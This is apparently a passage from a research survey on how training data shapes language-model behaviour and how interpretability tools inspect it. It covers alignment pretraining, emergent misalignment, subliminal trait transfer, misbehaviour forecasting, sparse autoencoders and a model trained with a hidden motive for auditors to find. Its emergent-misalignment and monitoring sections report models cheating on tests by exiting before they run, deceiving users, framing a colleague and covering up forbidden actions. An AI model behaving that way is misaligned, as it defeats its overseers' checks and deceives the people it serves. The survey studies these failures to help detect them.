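Tice and colleagues studied one such tendency. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model trained on them might learn to behave the same way. The researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma for an AI system and offering two choices, an aligned one that respects its developers' intentions and a misaligned one. They used these questions to compare four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

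For one model, the researchers removed text about AI using a word list that flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced such dilemmas and chose badly or well. Only 2,671 of the questions had matching documents, with an average of more than 2,700 of each kind per question. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

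| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 9% is less impressive than it looks, because the model's training data included thousands of accounts of almost the same dilemma that stated the right choice. The fall to 6% on the other questions is better evidence of a general effect, though the same AI model wrote both sets in the same format. Adding stories of bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, and only on the questions the stories matched.

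All four models then had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time, while the one trained on text about well-behaved AI still did so only 9% of the time. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Someone who had read only the pretraining data would probably have predicted that this model would do worse.

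Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well, even with about a tenth as many documents. The final model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

A later OpenAI paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, gives reason for caution. It describes a similar experiment on a model like o4-mini, a commercial system trained to reason at length before answering. Documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training.

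There is also evidence that documents can change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such effects are in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a task in which the model chooses a ship for a trade route, either to make the most profit or to follow a charter of rules.

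Baines and colleagues trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. On new cases where the two motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. A model first trained to seek profit was somewhat more stable. With 2% of opposing examples, its profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%.

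The model now acted to make a profit, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. An outsider who read the 190 million tokens and then questioned the model would therefore have misjudged its behavior. They would also have needed the fine-tuning examples to find the reason for it. Releases such as K2-Horizon have this weakness because they include only the pretraining data.

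The documents did have some effect beyond the fine-tuning examples. When those examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. Still, 53% is too low for a developer to rely on.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code without warning the user. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. An auditor could have found every security flaw in the dataset without expecting the model to start deceiving people about other subjects.

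Jose and Stastny studied a similar effect in Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it coding problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for passing them. The model learned to cheat, for example by making its program exit before the tests ran. It also became more misaligned in other situations, and was willing to frame a colleague, for example. When Jose and Stastny stated in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but did not become misaligned more broadly.

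The researchers then tried to achieve the same protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after the coding training, it was more misaligned than models that weren't trained on the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of breaking it.

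Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is less mysterious than it seems. Before fine-tuning a model, they averaged the internal activity that the narrow training data produced in it, then measured how far each test prompt's activity was from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to get more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. Researchers can calculate these distances in advance to predict which prompts will be more affected than others, but predicting whether a new dataset will cause harm at all is harder.

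Pretraining data may also matter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all of the training data. The mix of pretraining data hardly affected how far misalignment spread for an easy task, but for a harder task the spread seemed to depend on whether the pretraining data had included the misaligned version. If the same is true of real models, an auditor who reads only the fine-tuning data will sometimes miss part of the explanation.

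### Traits passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, the training data contain something wrong. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that don't refer to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another version, a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers.

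Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could do the same. Their teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They told the teacher to love an animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher given no favourite animal.

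The preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher than in the comparison student, and the preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The gains for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the gain for owls could have been due to chance. The effect was about as large when the teacher paraphrased insults to its preferred animal (18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles).

If this is right, even carefully checking the meaning of a synthetic dataset can't rule out a hidden trait. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping a record of which model produced the data and testing that model instead. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and relied mainly on other AI models to check the paraphrases, though they inspected flagged ones by hand. They also acknowledge that their significance tests compare answers to 50 questions, so the tests don't show how much the results would vary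 with a new batch of paraphrases.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves computation by leaving a layer's original parameters W₀ fixed and adding a small correction:

W = W₀ + cBA

where c is a constant and B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. The rank is the width of those tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, but a correction of rank 8 has only 16,000 numbers to train.

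Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment mainly on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, two small open-weight models. In Qwen, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. They think a correction of limited rank can't match the teacher's numbers directly, so training leads to a solution that also carries the preference.

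The prompt mattered just as much. Qwen normally starts each conversation with a line identifying it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. With this line present in both training and testing, a student at rank 32 named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. When the line was left out of testing, the figure was 12.9%. Switching off the correction at the word "Qwen" alone removed most of the effect, so the student had evidently associated the preference with a word that appeared in every training example.

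This is strong evidence that subliminal learning is fragile in these models. It doesn't show whether the paraphrase result has the same cause, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method. The results also differ in detail, as dolphins gave the largest effect in GPT-4.1 nano and none in Qwen. Even if the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it could still be harmful, because many people fine-tune models with LoRA.

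Nief's result is more reassuring for pretraining, which changes every parameter. If traits passed easily through full training, the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon's data would be a much greater worry. But neither team tested pretraining, and most of the evidence for subliminal learning comes from student models that were copies of their teachers.

### Predicting behaviour before training

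If people can't foresee these effects by reading the data, perhaps a model's internal activity gives a better warning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried this without training the model at all. They ran each training example through the original model and recorded its internal activity at the last token, as a list of numbers for each layer. They averaged these lists over the examples and added the average to the model's activity while it answered test questions:

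new activity = old activity + α × average

where α sets the strength. The idea is that the average contains faint traces of whatever the data would teach, and that adding it makes them visible in the answers.

They tested the method on datasets designed to create a preference without mentioning it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

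| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

Wang and colleagues don't give an overall success rate. In this table, the method got the direction right in three cases out of four and the size roughly right in two. For New York, it predicted that the preference would rise, but the preference almost vanished. With a larger Qwen model, it predicted 23.2% for pandas, but the true figure was 63.4%.

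A developer who hasn't trained the model also can't know which value of α is best. The researchers tried a range of values and reported the best result. The choice can reverse the prediction. With eight of the Reagan examples, α = 2 gave 21.0%, above the original 9.4%, but α = 3 gave only 2.4%, because strong additions make the model write nonsense.

They also tested how fine-tuning affects safety. Harmless instructions raised the share of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method predicted 52.10%. Insecure code raised it to 45.40% and secure code to 47.85%, so this experiment doesn't show the special effect of insecure code that Betley's team reported.

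The method's clearest advantage is that it took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. However, it needs access to the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues also tried it only on datasets whose examples were all biased or all normal, whereas real datasets are usually mixtures.

Chen, Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026). They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets of about 1,000 examples each and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. The task was to predict whether a dataset would make a particular model clearly worse in a particular way. They kept the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test. About 22% of the cases in that test showed such a change.

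Leading AI models did badly when Chen and colleagues simply showed them part of the data and asked for a forecast. On a version of the test where half the cases showed a change, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, no better than chance.

The researchers did better by dividing up the problem. An AI model searched the dataset and reported on anything corrupting in it. This report yielded two ratings, one for how consistently the data pushed towards the misbehaviour in question and one for how strongly it pushed towards any misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often that misbehaviour had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Given one case where misbehaviour rose and one where it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time.

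It also did better than a forecaster that was given information on how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so an outsider could use it on a closed model if the developer published the fine-tuning data and let people query the model.

Most of the forecaster's success came from the rating for misbehaviour in general. The forecaster may therefore work mainly on data with visible faults, and it would probably miss subliminal learning, because a reader would find nothing to rate in a list of numbers. Chen and colleagues also used the ratings to remove suspect examples from a real dataset. The resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer conversations. They have not tried the method on pretraining, where the data are millions of times larger and each experiment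 costs far more.

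## Inspecting the parameters across different architectures

Whatever a model learns from its data ends up in its parameters, so inspecting them might reveal things that nobody can find by reading the data, such as a preference passed on through sequences of numbers. But there are too many to read one by one. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. At one parameter per second, reading them all would take about 1,000 years for OLMo 2 and 89,000 years for Kimi K3.

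### Why a single parameter means nothing by itself

Different parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour, so reading them faster wouldn't help us understand a model. Suppose a neuron, a small unit inside a layer, multiplies its input by one parameter, replaces any negative result with zero, and then multiplies by a second parameter. If the parameters are 0.6 and 0.5, an input of 10 becomes 6 and then 3. If someone doubles the first parameter to 1.2 and halves the second to 0.25, the input becomes 12 and then 3 again. The final output stays the same for every input, so nobody could work out what the neuron does from the value 0.6 alone. Real neurons have thousands of inputs and outputs, but similar changes leave the output the same in many current models.

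Concepts are also spread over many parameters. For each token, a layer outputs a list of several thousand numbers, and a concept usually corresponds to a pattern across the whole list. Even a list of two numbers can represent three concepts. Suppose the pattern for "cat" is (1, 0), for "car" (−0.5, 0.87) and for "law" (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can test for a concept by multiplying the list by that concept's pattern, number by number, and adding up the results. A text about cats gives the list (1, 0), which scores 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for the other two. If the later layer ignores negative scores, only "cat" remains.

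A text about cats and cars produces the sum of their patterns, (0.5, 0.87), which scores about 0.5 for each of them and −1 for "law". The scores for cats and cars are lower than they would be for either concept alone, but they still identify the right concepts. If all three concepts occur together, their patterns cancel out and every score is zero. The arrangement therefore works only when few concepts occur at once. It also means any parameter that multiplies the first number affects all three concepts.

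Researchers call this superposition. For years it was the leading explanation for neurons that seem to have unrelated functions, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

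Cammarata thinks neurons develop in small, sensible steps, and only the end result looks arbitrary. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. Even if he is right, a list of jobs for more than a million neurons would not explain how they combine to produce a particular answer. But it would make finding an explanation much easier, because researchers could study the neurons directly without untangling them first.

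### Features, graphs and descriptions

Researchers who accept superposition try to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network trained on the first one's internal activity. It converts each list of numbers, x, into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from those features. In its standard form, training minimises

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

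where fᵢ is the strength of feature i (zero or more), dᵢ is its pattern, and λ sets the penalty for using features. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. In the example above, a good sparse autoencoder would turn (0.5, 0.87) back into one unit of "cat" and one of "car".

The features come without labels. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, but a large model can have millions of features, too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system that uses language models to write the labels and score them.

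The label researchers give a feature is a guess until they change the feature and see how the model's behavior changes. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the fall to a feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Turning the feature down brought accuracy back to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature caused the errors, at least for such questions, but it doesn't show which training examples produced the feature.

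Features can also help when nobody knows what to look for. OpenAI took 35 prompts that drew both good and bad answers from a misaligned model, and picked out the 100 features that contributed most to the difference. Many were plainly related to bad behaviour, with labels such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

An attribution graph covers more of the calculation by mapping, for a single prompt, which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the closest thing to a figure for the share of behaviour explained, but it is generous, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged their own success, and even a successful graph leaves out much of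 the calculation.

The newest tools skip the features and translate internal activity into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work together. The first copy receives the list of numbers that one layer outputs for one token, and writes a description of it. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reproductions. The researchers measure accuracy as

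1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the original lists)

which is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average list and 1 if it is always exactly right. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The 60% to 80% figure applies to the numbers in one layer, not to everything the model does, and the part that decides an answer could lie in the remainder. Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies using summaries of the text the model was reading, and this alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A good part of the final score may therefore come from describing the text rather than what the model does with it.

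The descriptions also contain made-up details. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Such errors remained about as common throughout training, which is unsurprising because the method does not directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

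Researchers can edit a description of a model's internal activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a rhyming couplet. At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal activity. About half the time, the model then ended its line with a word that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house".

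In another test, the researchers asked the model to do a sum with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91, present before the tool returned its result, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

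However, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their parameters are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they used the standard statistics of the time. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against rival explanations. Changing a feature and watching the result, as Goel and colleagues did, partly meets this standard, although Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal methods can mislead.

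### Anthropic gives up on complete explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain its models completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now prioritises work likely to improve safety within 18 months. He writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

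Urgency is another reason for the change. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

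Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

A change of priorities doesn't prove that complete explanation is impossible, and Cammarata is more hopeful about it than he used to be. But both teams work at companies that have the parameters and training data of their own models, so secrecy can't explain why they found the task so hard, and publishing the data would not by itself make it easy. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can hide behaviour in some kinds of model so well that no feasible inspection of the parameters would find it.

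### Do different designs learn different things from the same data?

Inspecting parameters is harder if every model has its own architecture. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to draw directly on any earlier token. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. Hybrids combine the two. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

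James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 blog post that these design choices hardly affect a model's behavior. In his experience, models of different designs became nearly the same when trained on the same data for long enough, so he concluded that the dataset determines how a model behaves. He gave no measurements. If he is right, custom architectures are a much weaker objection to open data, because anyone who knew the data would know most of what sets one model apart from another.

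In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models of several designs on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tests, but did worse on tasks that involved copying from the prompt, such as finding a number in a phone book. A hybrid in which 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

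Betker's claim therefore holds fairly well for average scores but not for every ability. The phone book result makes sense because a transformer can look back at the right entry once it is given the name, while a state-space model must have kept that entry in its summary before the question arrives. The models were trained on the same data, so only someone who knew their architectures could have predicted this difference.

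Design can also affect how easy a model is to interpret. When Cammarata and others first studied InceptionV1, an early image model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with improvements that other developers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. This evidence depends on one researcher's judgement of an image model, but it is a counterexample to the idea that departing from a familiar design must make a network more opaque.

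Any comparison between architectures has to allow for chance. For the PolyPythias project in 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained five small Pythia models, of 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, with new starting values and a new order for the data. They found that training mostly followed the same course, apart from a few outlying runs. When Izzo used these models to measure the effect of chance, two runs most often disagreed moderately about a string, whereas a model and the counts tended either to match closely or to differ almost completely.

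Models that behave similarly can have different parameters. Two training runs can produce neurons that do the same jobs in different places, so a map of one model's neurons doesn't show where to find them in the other. Researchers would have to map each new model separately, even if it had the same architecture and training data. A different architecture would add to the work.

### Which tools carry over

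Searching and counting the training text works the same way for every architecture, because a suffix array is built from the text alone. Outsiders can use the same index to study a transformer, a hybrid or a mixture of experts trained on that text, which is an advantage of open data over open weights.

Tools that read internal activity need retraining for each model, but the method seldom has to change. A sparse autoencoder only needs lists of numbers to learn from, and layers of every common design produce them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built separate text translators for three Claude models and released others for open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model is using partway through its calculation. It works out how small changes in a layer's activity would affect later results and averages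 these effects over many texts, leaving out those that give poor readings. This produces one table of numbers per layer. The public demonstration uses a Qwen model.

There is less evidence about unusual designs. Cammarata reports that the neurons in mixture-of-experts models look much like those in ordinary models, and that he found similar results in Kimi K3. In 2024 Arnab Sen Sharma and colleagues studied how Mamba, a state-space model, recalls facts. They used a technique developed on transformers, which swaps in activity from another prompt at one layer and one token to see whether the answer changes. It worked on Mamba too, and located the recall of facts in places similar to those in transformers. They had to adapt a second technique, which blocks attention between two tokens, because Mamba has no attention.

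Influence functions are likely to transfer less well to other architectures. EK-FAC, the approximation that makes them practical to compute, relies on each parameter multiplying one of a layer's inputs. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have this form, but each processes only some of the tokens, so there is less text from which to estimate its curvature. A tiny change in the parameters can also send a token to a different expert, which violates the formula's assumption that small changes have smoothly varying effects. State-space layers have some parameters that don't multiply an input in this way, such as those that set how quickly the layer's summary of earlier tokens fades. Researchers would need to treat these separately or leave them out.

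Custom designs mostly make models harder to explain. Tools built for a particular component are the most likely to fail. For example, a new kind of attention, like the one in K2-Horizon's 36-billion-parameter model, could require researchers to redefine what these tools look for.

### Using the parameters and the data together

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written entirely in English. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model still replied in Russian when they changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions of the model's activity also referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it.

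From the model's internal activity, the researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. They searched the training data and found such examples. They don't report retraining the model without them, so the causal link is plausible but not proven. Outsiders with only the weights could have made the same guess, but they could not have checked it against the training data.

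Anthropic has also tested how well auditors can work without the training data. According to its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. In earlier experiments, interpretability tools had helped auditors find the motive by leading them to the training data that caused it. Without those data, an AI auditor using a new tool that translates the model's internal activity into text found the motive only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The new tool also takes a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens to describe the activity at a single token.

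A more systematic way to combine the two is to pick a component inside a model and estimate which training passages caused it to form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this for induction heads. Each layer's attention consists of several units called heads, and an induction head is one that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Marta Quill" and later has "Marta" again, the head makes "Quill" more likely as the next word, even if that name appears nowhere in the training data.

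The researchers changed the influence formula in two ways. They replaced the probability of an answer with a score for how well the head does its job, and they considered only the head's own parameters. The influence of a passage z is then

−∇f(θₕ)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₕ)

where θₕ is the head's parameters, f is its score, and Hₕ is the EK-FAC approximation to the curvature for those parameters alone. They applied this to four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored every passage used in the part of training when induction heads appear. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published the data, their order and the checkpoints.

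Chen and colleagues then repeated that part of training, either duplicating or skipping the most influential passages, which made up at most 10% of the total. Duplicating them made the heads develop faster, and skipping them slowed their development. Doing the same with randomly chosen passages had little effect. Few attribution studies check their estimates this directly, and it was possible here only because the models are so small.

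The most influential passages were highly repetitive. Many came from LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, or XML, a format for structured data. One contained only the letters "Aczg" repeated many times. This makes sense for a component that continues repeated patterns, but an auditor reading the corpus would probably have dismissed the "Aczg" passage as rubbish, and developers' filters often remove such text. Someone inspecting only the parameters could have found the head without learning that meaningless text had helped to form it.

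Chen and colleagues overstate their results when they say their experiments confirm that these passages are necessary for the heads. Models trained without them reached about the same head scores, only later. The score kept rising even when the researchers skipped a random 95% of the passages. Influential passages were also spread evenly through training, although the heads appeared quite suddenly, and passages from earlier or later stages could replace those from the crucial period. The heads seem to form once a model has processed enough text of almost any kind, though sooner if the text is repetitive.

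Many researchers think that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. Chen and colleagues measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. The measure improved sooner when they sped up the heads' development and got worse when they held the heads back. But extra repetitive text might also teach a model to use earlier text in ways that don't involve the heads, and the researchers accept that some other factor could be at work.

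The researchers also tried to use the finding to generate training text. They gave DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, the 2,000 most influential passages for the smallest Pythia model and had it extract the patterns and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this synthetic text raised the head scores of all four models by 9.8% to 15.8% by the end of the period studied. For the largest model, synthetic text based on its own influential passages raised the score by only 2.6%. If this holds more widely, researchers could save compute by finding useful passages with a small model and applying the results to a large one. But adding more of the synthetic text eventually worked less well than adding real passages, probably because the synthetic text repeated the same few patterns.

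The method leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on other heads in earlier layers that keep track of the previous token, and a passage that improves those earlier heads would help the induction head without showing up in its score. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, where the top passages again had recognisable patterns, but retraining those models would have cost too much. The evidence that the chosen passages affect the heads therefore comes from models at most a two-hundredth the size of the largest OLMo 2, all transformers.

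## Whether people can judge a model from its data

The methods described so far require programming skill, a lot of computing power or both. But some supporters of open data expect it to help ordinary users too. Hajishirzi, for example, suggested that explanations based on training data would build public trust. Researchers have tested simpler versions of this idea by showing people some of a system's training data, or a description of it, and asking them what they think of the system.

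### A pattern in photographs

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three online experiments with 769 people in total. The researchers built 12 versions of a prototype that was supposed to read emotions from faces, and showed participants photographs from its training data, sorted into happy and sad.

In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so race and emotion were confounded. A system trained on such data can learn to use race instead of expression. If it learns from 50 happy white faces and 50 sad Black ones, the rule "white means happy" gets all 100 right but then labels every smiling Black person as sad. In the second experiment, participants might see only white faces in both categories. Race doesn't predict emotion in that data, but a system trained only on white faces will probably make more mistakes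 on Black faces.

The third experiment had five versions of the data: happy white faces and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a mix in which race and emotion were unrelated. Most participants in the first two experiments were white, so the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white people for the third.

Penn State's account of the research, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, reports that the researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most people noticed no bias. They became suspicious mainly when they saw the system make mistakes, such as misreading Black faces while reading white ones correctly. According to Chen, people who saw such mistakes ignored the training data and judged the system by its results.

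Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a bias, but often only when Black faces represented unhappiness. They seem to have reacted to a negative portrayal of their own group rather than been better at checking data in general.

The participants' answers don't quite support Sundar's statement to Penn State that people missed the pattern "even when it was staring them in the face". Someone could see that every happy face was white and still expect equal treatment, because they didn't know that a system can learn from such a pattern. A sentence of explanation might fix that, but it wouldn't help someone who hadn't seen the pattern.

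Weak evidence suggests that people can see differences between groups when someone tells them what to compare. In a small pilot with artificial data, Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, showed students and colleagues plots of red and blue dots, presented as a spot-the-difference game. People were more likely to report a difference when the groups were more unequal, though the wording of the question also affected their answers. Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants had a harder task, since nobody had told them to compare races.

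### Why higher trust is not better understanding

People do notice some faults in training data. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, told 430 people about an "Emotion Reader" trained on nearly 10,000 faces that volunteers had labelled. About half the participants saw a sample in which every label was right, and they rated the labels' accuracy at 6.10 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. The rest saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong, and their average rating was 1.77. But in an earlier poster by the same researchers, users rated racially balanced and imbalanced data as equally biased. People may have missed this fault because a link between race and emotion appears only when someone compares several photographs, whereas a wrong label is visible in a single one.

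Some participants then saw the system classify two white and two Black faces. For one group it got all four right, and for another it got only the white faces right. The table gives Chen and Sundar's estimates of how competent and reliable people thought the system was, on the same scale.

| Results shown | Data seemed less credible | Data seemed moderately credible | Data seemed more credible |
|---|---|---|---|
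| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| All four faces right | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Only the white faces right | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

When people had no results to look at, they relied heavily on the data to judge the system. Once they saw biased results, their opinion of the data hardly affected their judgment. This is sensible, because a system trained on accurate labels can still be unfair.

Other kinds of trust didn't adjust in the same way. Accurate labels made the data seem more credible, which raised people's willingness to follow the system's advice by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, even after they had seen it fail on both Black faces. Their emotional trust rose too. Both kinds of trust were still low on average, at 3.06 for willingness to follow advice and 2.59 for emotional trust. Some people may have thought four faces were too few to judge by. A system that gets any face right half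 the time would produce this exact pattern once in 16 tries.

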